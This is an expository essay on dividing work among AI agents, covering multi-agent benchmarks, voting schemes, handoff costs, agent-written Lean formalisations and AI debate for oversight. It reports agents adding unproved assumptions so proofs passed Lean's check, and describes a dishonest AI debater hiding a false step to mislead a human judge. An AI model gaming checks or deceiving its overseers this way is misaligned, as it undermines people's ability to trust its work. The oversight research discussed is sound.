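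Teams of agents did worst in the game Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had any real work to do. The messages between them used up computation that a single agent could spend on the task. Part of the loss therefore comes from a poor split, so the result doesn't show that every way of splitting these tasks would fail.

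A central checker seems to help. Centralised teams did better than independent ones on everything except the command-line tasks. Each model attempted only 20 of those, so its success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' written records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Counting failed tasks instead gives factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and in the statistical analysis error growth had no significant effect of its own on success.

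Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from features such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37 percent of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). Its predictions identified the best of the five structures in 87 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. But these combinations came from the same six sets of tasks used to fit the equation, and success rates on a new set were hard to predict.

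The equation has no direct measure of how well a task splits. Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity, including how much later steps depend on earlier ones, but financial analysis and Minecraft scored nearly the same (0.41 and 0.42) despite their opposite results. They attributed the difference in results to decomposability, which they judged from what the agents had done.

### Bridges between steps

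In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to infer a task's structure from a record of an agent's work. Each step is a point in a graph, and a line joins an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action clearly worse. A line is a bridge edge if removing it splits the graph into separate parts.

Suppose an agent spends steps 1 to 5 finding the cheapest supplier and steps 6 to 10 writing an order. If the later steps need only the supplier's name, which step 5 passes to step 6, the line between those two steps is a bridge. If step 8 also needs a delivery date from step 2, two lines connect the groups. Neither is a bridge, because removing one leaves the groups connected by the other.

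Removing all the bridges leaves groups of steps, and the bridges join these groups into a tree. If bridges joined any groups in a loop, each bridge in the loop would have a second route between its ends, so removing that bridge would not disconnect anything.

Splitting at a bridge also reduces how much the agents have to read. A language model uses its whole history at every step, so if each of the ten steps adds one page, a single agent reads 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 pages. If two agents take five steps each, each agent reads 10 pages of its own work. The second also reads the page with the supplier's name at each of its five steps, so the two agents read 25 pages in total.

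Yuan and colleagues drew matrices for two records, with the steps listed in order along both sides. In a command-line task, many steps depended on much earlier ones, so the entries were spread widely. In an everyday task, most entries were close to the diagonal. The second matrix resembles Simon's, but Simon allowed many links between blocks, provided they were weak, whereas a bridge has to be the only link between two groups and can be of any strength. For example, if the supplier's name is wrong, the whole order is wrong.

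Looking only for bridges misses many good splits. An order that needs both a name and a date is still easy to hand to a second agent. A ring of dependencies has no bridges, although its treewidth is only 2. The test also deletes one step at a time, so it can miss a fact that two earlier steps both contain, because deleting either step leaves the fact in the other.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing team methods and their own method, SAIGE. SAIGE starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge, and agents look up one another's results when they need them. The table gives the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

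| Tasks | Single agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing whole software libraries | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming task, and SAIGE roughly matched it. Splitting the work helped more with research reports and everyday tasks. Results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna followed a similar pattern. Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to programming tasks being more tightly coupled, with fewer bridges, but they reached this explanation by examining the records after the experiments.

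The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average. Cutting them all would leave nearly four groups of steps, and SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents. It scored 62.5 with two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six. With four agents, letting them start further agents reduced the score to 66.4, and a third level reduced it to 63.2. These results count against deep trees like Ought's, but tasks with so few bridges leave little for the lower levels of a tree to do.

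The best team size also depends on what people measure. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web development and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. The total amount of text still rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents cost more to run than one. This part of the study did not measure the quality of the work.

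SAIGE has to predict the bridges before the work is finished. It scored 0.66 on the everyday tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and imaginary bridges. A single missing link can stall a team. In one task, several agents had to compile the game Doom for a simulated processor, whose memory layout determined the correct compiler settings. The predicted graph left out the link between the layout and the settings, so one agent kept changing settings that weren't causing the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing the game, and neither made progress.

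### A million steps in a row

If each step depends only on the one before it, the graph is a chain and every line in it is a bridge. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits such a chain, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, at every step. The puzzle takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone solved it reliably only up to five or six discs.

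Each agent made one move. It received the method for solving the puzzle, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. Each of the 20 discs is on one of three pegs, and the discs on a peg are always in order of size, so 32 bits are enough to record the positions. The steps are strongly coupled, since one wrong move can spoil everything after it, but very little information passes between them.

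An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has almost no chance of making a million without a mistake. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer when it was three votes ahead of every other. To calculate the effect, suppose that each vote is independent and right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *v* votes, the right answer wins with probability

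1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*v*).

The table uses this formula to show the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of completing all the moves without an error.

| Chance that a vote is wrong | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or more | no lead is enough | – |

Voting works only if the right move is the agent's most likely answer. If an agent is right 45 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of ten votes reduces the chance of accepting the right answer to 12 percent. A reliable test of each step, like the one for machine-checked proofs, would remove this condition, because a right answer would pass even if it were rare.

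Errors in the votes also have to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues discarded very long or badly formatted answers because they found that these were often signs of confusion. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. With these precautions, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini completed the puzzle without an error.

Giving each agent more moves would make voting much more expensive, because agents rarely agree on every move in a long sequence. With a 1 percent error rate and the same required lead, the whole task would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per agent and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

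Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method, the division into steps and the compact description of the state. They chose the puzzle, which a short program can also solve, to test whether agents can carry out a known method, separately from whether they can find one. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, agents also proposed ways to split the task and voted on them, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to split.

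People working on an open research question usually can't pass on their progress in a form as compact as the positions of the discs in the Tower of Hanoi. In Ought's relay experiment, the notes on one problem filled ten pages.

### When does a handoff pay?

A summary that replaces the full record may leave out something the next agent needs. But an agent that keeps its full history may make more mistakes as the history gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the reliability lost by starting from a summary (the handoff tax) with the reliability lost by working with a longer history (the attention tax).

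Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each transaction adds *k* = 400 more, and a summary has *s* = 300. They measure the loss at each step as −ln(1 − the chance of failure), so that losses add up over the task. In the example, the loss at a step with *c* tokens of context is 0.002 + λ*c*, where λ is 0.000005. A new agent has about a 1 percent chance of failing at a transaction. For an agent that keeps its whole history, that chance rises to about 5 percent at the 22nd transaction and 19 percent at the hundredth. Each handoff adds a loss of *h* = 0.02, or about a 2 percent chance of failure.

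Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. At transaction *t*, a single agent would have *t* − 1 earlier transactions in its context, while the new agent has only a summary. The single agent's extra loss is therefore λ(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Over *L* transactions, these extra losses add up to (*L* − 1)(λ*kL*/2 − λ*s*). The *L* − 1 handoffs cost (*L* − 1)*h*, so splitting does better when

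*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so splitting does better when there are 22 or more transactions. This threshold is the crossover depth.

But handing over after every transaction is wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about the square root of 2*h*/(λ*k*), or 4.5 in the example. The table shows the chance of getting the whole ledger right.

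| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration, then measured the two losses for a real model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to keep a running balance. Some transactions reversed an earlier one or released money that an earlier one had put on hold, identifying the earlier transaction only by its reference number. A handoff note that omitted the earlier transaction's amount could therefore cause a mistake several transactions later.

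The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 percent with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71 percent with more than 36,000. From these rates and a measured handoff tax of about 0.036, Anchan and Sen calculated that using a new agent every five transactions should start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10. They compared their predictions with results on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths.

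| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The split system also reached the correct final balance more often. At depth 20 it did so on 64 percent of ledgers, compared with 49 percent, and at depth 100 on 10 percent, compared with none.

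The predictions were fairly accurate, but Anchan and Sen ran no ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the crossover. Its position is uncertain, with a range of about 6 to 27 transactions. They settled the details of the calculation after finishing all the runs, and they tested only one model on this task. At depth 20, the split system generated twice as much text as the single agent, mostly in handoff notes, but at depth 100 the amounts were about equal.

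How much a long context hurts a model's performance depends on what counts as a failure. In another experiment, the same model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic was about as accurate as without the text, but at the greatest length it left out the required answer line in about a quarter of its responses. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this without splitting the task.

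Anchan and Sen describe a study in which Xu and colleagues divided long inputs into pieces and distinguished three sources of error: dependence between the pieces, the model's growing confusion as a piece gets longer, and mistakes in combining the answers. Dividing the input helped when confusion grew quickly with length and the pieces didn't depend too much on one another. For example, different agents can count how often each chapter of a novel mentions rain. But to decide whether the ending contradicts a promise in the first chapter, one agent probably has to see both passages.

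### Can a team beat one agent with the same information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that it can't. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team's members would pass on from *C*. Since the messages are made from *C*, they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

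*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

This is the data processing inequality from information theory. A single agent could write the same messages to itself and answer from those alone, so at its best it does at least as well as the team. Ao and colleagues, whose work Anchan and Sen summarise, proved a similar theorem for any network of decision-makers that receives no new information from outside.

The theorems assume that a single agent makes full use of its context, however long. In Anchan and Sen's model, this means λ is 0. The attention tax then disappears, every handoff is a pure loss, and one agent is always at least as good as a team. The two sides therefore agree about an ideal agent but not about agents that overlook things in a long history. Tran and Kiela's experiments also suggest that this assumption matters. Single agents did better on questions that require several facts, but teams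 did better when the context was heavily corrupted.

In Anchan and Sen's model, teams do better because each agent works with a short context. A single agent that regularly replaced its history with a summary would have the same advantage and the same handoff tax.

Factored cognition also doesn't need to beat a single agent at equal computation, since Christiano's training method lets the team use much more computation than one copy. The theorems are still relevant, because developers could instead use the extra computation to let one agent think for longer. Anchan and Sen work out when it is better to let many copies vote on a single step.

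Suppose one copy is wrong 16 percent of the time, and thinking for longer can reduce this to 8 percent but no further. Suppose also that in some fraction of cases all the copies give the same answer, right or wrong, and that otherwise they err independently. With enough copies, voting removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. This leaves an error rate of about 3 percent if the copies answer alike in a fifth of cases, 8 percent if they do so in half, and 13 percent if they do so in four fifths. Voting is therefore better than thinking for longer only when the copies answer alike in less than about half of cases.

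A theorem by Tang and colleagues shows that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. According to Anchan and Sen, the advantage comes from letting several agents attempt every step without penalising the team for the extra attempts. The model has no handoffs and no loss from long contexts, so it shows the value of repeated attempts but provides little evidence about splitting.

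### Do stronger models leave less to split?

Some ways of splitting a task become unnecessary as models improve. EleutherAI, a research group, gave OpenAI's early model GPT-3 sums with nested brackets. Writing out one step at a time raised the model's accuracy from 15 to 66 percent on the simplest sums and from 1.6 to 17 percent on the most deeply nested ones. Current models can do such sums without this help. On a set of mathematical word problems, writing out the steps made almost no difference to GPT-3's accuracy, which stayed close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps were still too hard.

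Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks, and they consider this their most reliable result. Better models will pass that level on more tasks. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since a team can raise a 90 percent success rate by at most 11 percent. The effect is also hard to separate from the structure of the tasks, because Minecraft crafting and fixing software both had high single-agent scores. Single agents scored highest on office tasks, at 62.9 percent, yet decentralised teams still did 5.6 percent better.

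In Anchan and Sen's formula, a model that uses long contexts better has a smaller λ. Halving λ in the ledger example moves the crossover from 22 to 42 transactions, so a single agent can handle longer ledgers before splitting helps. But a better model may also write better handoff notes, and if that halves *h* too, the crossover returns to 22. So λ alone doesn't determine whether stronger models will make splitting less useful.

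SAIGE's results are consistent with teams having a smaller advantage when the underlying model is stronger. On everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 18 points higher than a single agent when both used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12 points higher when both used GPT-5.6 Luna, which was the better of the two models as a single agent. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

Other ways of dividing a task help only once models can do the individual parts. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to follow investors' transactions through long tables of prices. An expert divided the task so that separate agents handled each investor. The older model GPT-4o barely improved, from 22.1 to 22.6. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, even though its starting score was already above the level at which Kim and colleagues found that teams usually stop helping. Automatic methods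 for organising teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task.

As agents improve, short tasks therefore stop being worth splitting once one agent can do them reliably, and long tasks become worth splitting once agents can do the parts well enough. Iterated amplification needs a continuing supply of new tasks worth splitting, since the model gets stronger in every round. In the investor experiment, the large gain also depended on an expert who knew where to divide the task, and harder tasks will need a person or model that can do the same.

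## Is an answer easier to split for checking than for finding?

Many people can check an answer in parts even if one person had to solve the whole problem. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on it for a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and had almost given up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would close the gap. Nobody could have assigned that insight to an assistant as a subtask. But once Wiles had written the proof down, other mathematicians could check its 129 pages step by step.

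The same difference appears in small problems. Someone factoring 8,633 may have to try 23 primes before reaching 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, which two people could split, with one computing 89 × 90 and the other 89 × 7.

Someone splitting up a search has to know where the parts are before solving the problem, which is often impossible. People can split up a check once they have the finished argument, and whoever found the answer can supply its steps. Splitting the check this way could help people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at finding answers. A system would give its answer with an argument in small steps, and assistants would each check one. This works only if each assistant can judge a step without knowing the rest of the argument, and if the answer is right whenever all the steps are.

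### A lemma's statement as an interface

Mathematics written for a computer comes closest to meeting both conditions. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. The statement of a lemma is the whole interface, because a proof that uses the lemma depends only on what the lemma states, not on how it was proved. The proof checker provides the local check. If a proof applied a lemma about positive numbers to zero, Lean would reject it because it would lack the required proof that zero is positive.

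A worker can also use a lemma before anyone has proved it, so a long chain of results need not be proved in order. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes the formalisation of a theorem about finite groups, meaning its translation into such a language. The formalisation has 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies, or about six per statement, and its longest chain has 458 levels. The AI system that wrote it worked on independent tasks in parallel but made, one at a time, any changes that might affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks.

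Translating a proof into Lean is a large task because the translator has to supply every step that a human author leaves out, but it can take much less time than finding the proof. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise the solution.

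### How two very large proofs were divided

Tao (2025) describes a standard way for a group to formalise a long proof. People write a readable plan, called a blueprint, that breaks the theorem into small lemmas, and volunteers then formalise the lemmas. In 2026, two companies gave AI agents far longer proofs to formalise than any that volunteers had finished.

In August, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform as built around a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which statements were ready to work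 on.

The agents wrote nearly all of these statements. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and took the opening part of the proof from a blueprint by mathematicians at Imperial College London, so they did not have to discover the main route.

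Anthropic then tried a much larger team without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that Anthropic gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements (the final theorem and 59 milestones). The agents also received the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. One agent's job was to divide the work among the other 999. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database, and finished in 28.7 hours.

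The second project was the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which formalised the classification in 24 days. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes the division of work in more detail. On 1 October, Axiom drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The next day, agents began claiming tasks from a shared list. Some split theorems or wrote proofs, while others reviewed statements or combined finished code. An agent that needed an unproved result could pass it on as a new task, and human mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.

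| | Fermat, first team | Fermat, second team | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| **Time** | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| **Length in Lean** | 13 million lines | One-seventh of the first | 43.1 million lines |
| **Starting division** | Published proof, split further by agents | 60 statements from Anthropic | 108 milestones from Axiom |

The second team had a newer model and a list of milestones from people who had already seen the theorem formalised, so its speed doesn't show that 1,000 agents with a leader are better organised than a few dozen with Prove2Me.

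In all three cases, human mathematicians had found the proof and published it in sections, theorems and lemmas before any agent started. The projects therefore show that agents can divide the checking of a very long argument, including filling in its missing steps. They are much weaker evidence that agents can divide the search for a new proof. Unlike the isolated workers in Ought's tree, the agents could also read one another's statements and notes.

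### Where the division had to be redone

Lean can check a proof but not whether the statement is the one the project needs. Early in the classification project, agents kept adding assumptions to the statements they had to prove. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries on the assumption that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the agents' proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on assumptions nobody had proved.

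A statement can also be false, and then time spent trying to prove it is wasted. In the first Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma using a general argument. Another agent then worked out a particular case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof. Two days earlier, agents had corrected a false statement and proved the whole branch above it in less than three hours.

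The agents were bad at estimating the size of subtasks. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another noticed that the proof idea relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months. On the tenth day, an agent finished a step rated at "weeks" in a little over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part. A planner who divided the work equally in advance would have badly misjudged both tasks. A shared list of open statements let the agents change their plans as they learned more.

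On 13 October, the classification project almost stopped. Dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were so complicated that agents could prove one new result after another without knowing how much closer they were to the goal. Every small proof passed its local check, but nobody had established that the proofs would together give the result the project needed. Axiom split the tasks into smaller, clearer pieces and required the agents to show how the pieces combined into that result.

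Errors in the published proof sometimes forced changes elsewhere. A lemma in one book states that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a case where one quantity was 1 and the equation required 2. Replacing "equal" with an inequality repaired the lemma, but a later argument needed the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases this left open. A more serious error affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main tools of the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom consulted two group theory experts, and the agents proved a new result to get around the faulty step.

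These cases fit a pattern that *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes in long formalisations generally: statements drift, dependencies tangle and local repairs damage distant work. Lean separates the proofs almost completely, but the statements remain coupled. Strengthening a lemma makes it harder to prove, while weakening it may break every proof that uses it. Someone therefore has to consider both whether a lemma can be proved and whether it is strong enough for its uses, but nobody has to read both its proof and the proofs that use it.

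### Checking one step in ordinary language

Most questions that people want help with have no proof checker. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could check the steps of an argument instead. It prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, with quotations from the reviews as evidence. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. If participants accepted every step of the good arguments and rejected at least one step of each bad one, a group could judge an argument without any member reading all of it.

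The method caught some arguments for false claims because participants found a step implausible. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle as it stood, even though the arguments had only one to five steps. Ought expected larger trees, other kinds of evidence and different guidelines for participants to improve the results.

Disagreement about individual steps matters more as arguments get longer. Suppose participants wrongly reject a sound step 15 percent of the time, and an argument passes only if all its steps do. A sound argument with five steps then passes 44 percent of the time. If a majority of three people decides each step and they err independently, this rises to 73 percent. The first formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem used 29,511 theorems, so even a checker that wrongly rejected one sound proof in 10,000 would accept the whole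 formalisation only about 5 percent of the time. Lean makes much longer arguments possible because it gives the same answer every time.

Participants who see only one step also lack context that may change its meaning. Suppose the claim is that a reviewer liked a film, and the evidence is the sentence "I have never laughed so much." This supports the claim if the film is a comedy, but not if it is a tragedy. Adding the film's genre to the step would fix this example, but the person who writes the step has to foresee the need, and someone defending a false claim has a reason to leave the genre out.

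### Errors that nobody can find

AI debate is meant to expose such omissions. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each can attack the weakest point in the other's argument. Debate also leaves the judge much less to check. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The debater who disputes the top claim chooses one of the ten below it, then one of the ten below that, and after six choices the judge has to examine only one claim.

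The theoretical results on debate assume the debaters argue perfectly, but a debater who knows a conclusion is wrong may not know where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks sound but at least one is false. Neither debater can find the false step, so the honest one can't point the judge to a specific error.

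Someone could argue in 24 steps that 8,633 is prime, with each step asserting that a different prime up to 89 doesn't divide it. Of these steps, 23 are true, and an opponent can find the false one quickly because the number is so small. If the number is instead the product of two secret 300-digit primes, a debater could divide the range of possible factors into a billion parts and assert that none of them contains a factor. All but one of the billion assertions would be true. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing either factor, so an honest opponent can be sure that one assertion is false and still have only a one in a billion chance of picking it.

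In this case, the honest debater could win by showing the judge the result of the test. Winning is more difficult when the honest debater's reasons, such as long experience with similar questions, are hard to put into steps. The judge also can't reject a long argument just because the opponent says it contains an error nobody can find, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

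People checking an obfuscated argument can test the whole but not the parts, as with a safe whose dials don't click when each is set correctly. Asking for more detail makes the error harder to find if it only adds steps where the error could be.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

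The estimator no longer has to find the error. Suppose a dishonest prover offers 1,000 steps that must all be true, and one is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator might give every step a 99.5 percent probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7 percent, so the argument gives little support to the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to point to a step that deserves a clearly higher probability. But the prover would itself assign each step a probability of only 99.9 percent, since any of the 1,000 could equally be the false one, so it can gain very little by disputing any single estimate.

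An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover by giving each of 1,000 true steps a probability of 99.5 percent, which again lowers the probability of the conclusion to 0.7 percent. The honest prover can show that a step is certain, but this corrects an error of only half a percentage point, which may be too small for the debate to detect reliably.

For this reason, the protocol guarantees success for an honest prover only when a stable argument exists. Informally, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its steps barely change the probability of its conclusion. The argument with 1,000 steps is not stable. Suppose instead that a conclusion needs support from most of 101 independent measurements, each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, and this remains true if each measurement is right only 69.5 percent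 of the time.

Stability is therefore a condition on how the parts of an argument combine. A sum of cost estimates is stable, but a long chain of uncertain lemmas is not. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can be stable even if it is very long. An argument that a program has no security flaws usually can't be, because a single missed flaw makes its conclusion false.

A claim can have both stable and unstable arguments, and one stable argument is enough to support it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem for reasons beyond its written proof, such as the examples they have tested and the other results that agree with it. The classification of finite simple groups needed 34 noteworthy corrections, yet all of them could be made without changing the list of groups. The published proof was broken as a chain of written steps, but its conclusion was much more robust, perhaps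 because experts who had worked with these groups for decades would have noticed a missing group. Such reasons may form a stable argument, but they are also the hardest for people to write down as separate steps.

Long chains are still acceptable when each step can be made certain. The proof assistant Lean does this for mathematics, so small doubts don't accumulate there. The difficult cases are long chains of reasoning about the world, where no step is certain and the conclusion depends on every step.

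Experiments on debate have mostly involved easier arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76 percent correctly with a debate and 48 percent without. A program compared the debaters' quotations with the text, which gave the judges a local check on the evidence. An honest debater could find any error by rereading the story, so the results show that debate can help when information is hidden from the judges, but they don't test debate on arguments whose errors the debaters can't find.

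### What a check of every step can miss

Even when every step passes a reliable check, the whole may have a fault. Prove2Me checked each theorem against the statements of the results it used. In principle, one agent could prove statement A from statement B while another proved B from A. Both proofs would be correct, but neither statement would be established. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, the agents therefore described the result as awaiting a further check. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project to confirm that everything rested on Lean's three standard axioms.

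This fault is easy to check for once someone has thought of it, because a program can search the list of dependencies for loops without reading any proofs. Other properties of the whole matter less for correctness but affect how people can use the result. Because the agents proved each theorem separately, about two in five statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Moving to a newer version of Lean and its library meant changing 26 percent of the files. No local check could have caught the repetition, because a repeated lemma is as correct as the original.

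Checking every step also doesn't give anyone an understanding of the proof. The published files contain no comments, and Claude itself judged the proof unreadable as mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He was still enthusiastic about it as a way of checking proofs. Checking is enough if people only want to know whether a theorem is true. Someone who supervises an AI system usually also wants to know why it recommends a plan, to judge whether the same reasons will apply next time.

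In ordinary language, a word can change meaning between steps of an argument. One example is the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore feathers can't be dark. One assistant would accept the first step and another the second, each choosing the meaning of "light" that makes the step true. Lean prevents this by tying every name to one definition. A shared list of definitions would similarly help human checkers, but it would widen the interface.

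Omissions are harder to catch. A report that recommends one of two transit designs could contain only true sentences and sound calculations and still mislead by leaving out the cost of land. Each assistant would approve the part they checked. In debate, the opponent has a reason to mention the missing cost, so the judge may hear about it. Without an opponent, the person in charge could ask another assistant what the report leaves out, but that assistant would have to read the whole report and know enough about transit systems to imagine a better report.

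## How can one recognise a problem that will not split?

A finished proof shows which lemmas each step uses, but someone planning to split an unfinished problem can only write down what they expect each part to need from the others. Engineers record these expected dependencies in a table called a design structure matrix. Steward (1981), in *The design structure system*, used it for projects with circular dependencies between tasks, where planners have to decide which values to estimate and how to repeat the work.

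### Six tasks for a drone

Suppose a team is designing a small camera drone and lists six tasks.

| Task | Needs information from |
|---|---|
| Price | All the other tasks |
| Charger | Battery |
| Frame | Camera, battery |
| Motors | Frame |
| Battery | Motors |
| Camera | Nothing |

The frame has to carry the camera and the battery, so its designer needs both weights. The motors depend on the weight of the loaded frame, and the battery depends on how much power the motors draw.

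In the matrix, every task has a row and a column, in the same order. An X in a row marks a task whose result the row's task needs. If the team works down the rows, an X to the left of the diagonal marks a task already finished, and an X to the right marks one not yet done. In the order above, eight of the ten Xs are on the right.

To find a better order, the planner moves a task to the front if it needs nothing from the remaining tasks, and to the end if no remaining task needs it. The camera goes first, the charger second to last and the price last. Neither move works for the other three tasks, which form a block because the frame needs the battery, the battery needs the motors and the motors need the frame. In a larger matrix, the planner treats each such loop as a single task and continues.

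| | Camera | Frame | Motors | Battery | Charger | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera** | – | | | | | |
| **Frame** | X | – | | X | | |
| **Motors** | | X | – | | | |
| **Battery** | | | X | – | | |
| **Charger** | | | | X | – | |
| **Price** | X | X | X | X | X | – |

*A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) states that every correct method finds the same blocks. The results may differ only in the order of tasks within a block and the order of tasks that could run in parallel.

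One X remains to the right of the diagonal, so the team can start by guessing the battery's weight. Steward called this tearing. *Tearing a DSM* recommends making as few guesses as possible and keeping them inside the smallest blocks, because the team will repeat the innermost work most often.

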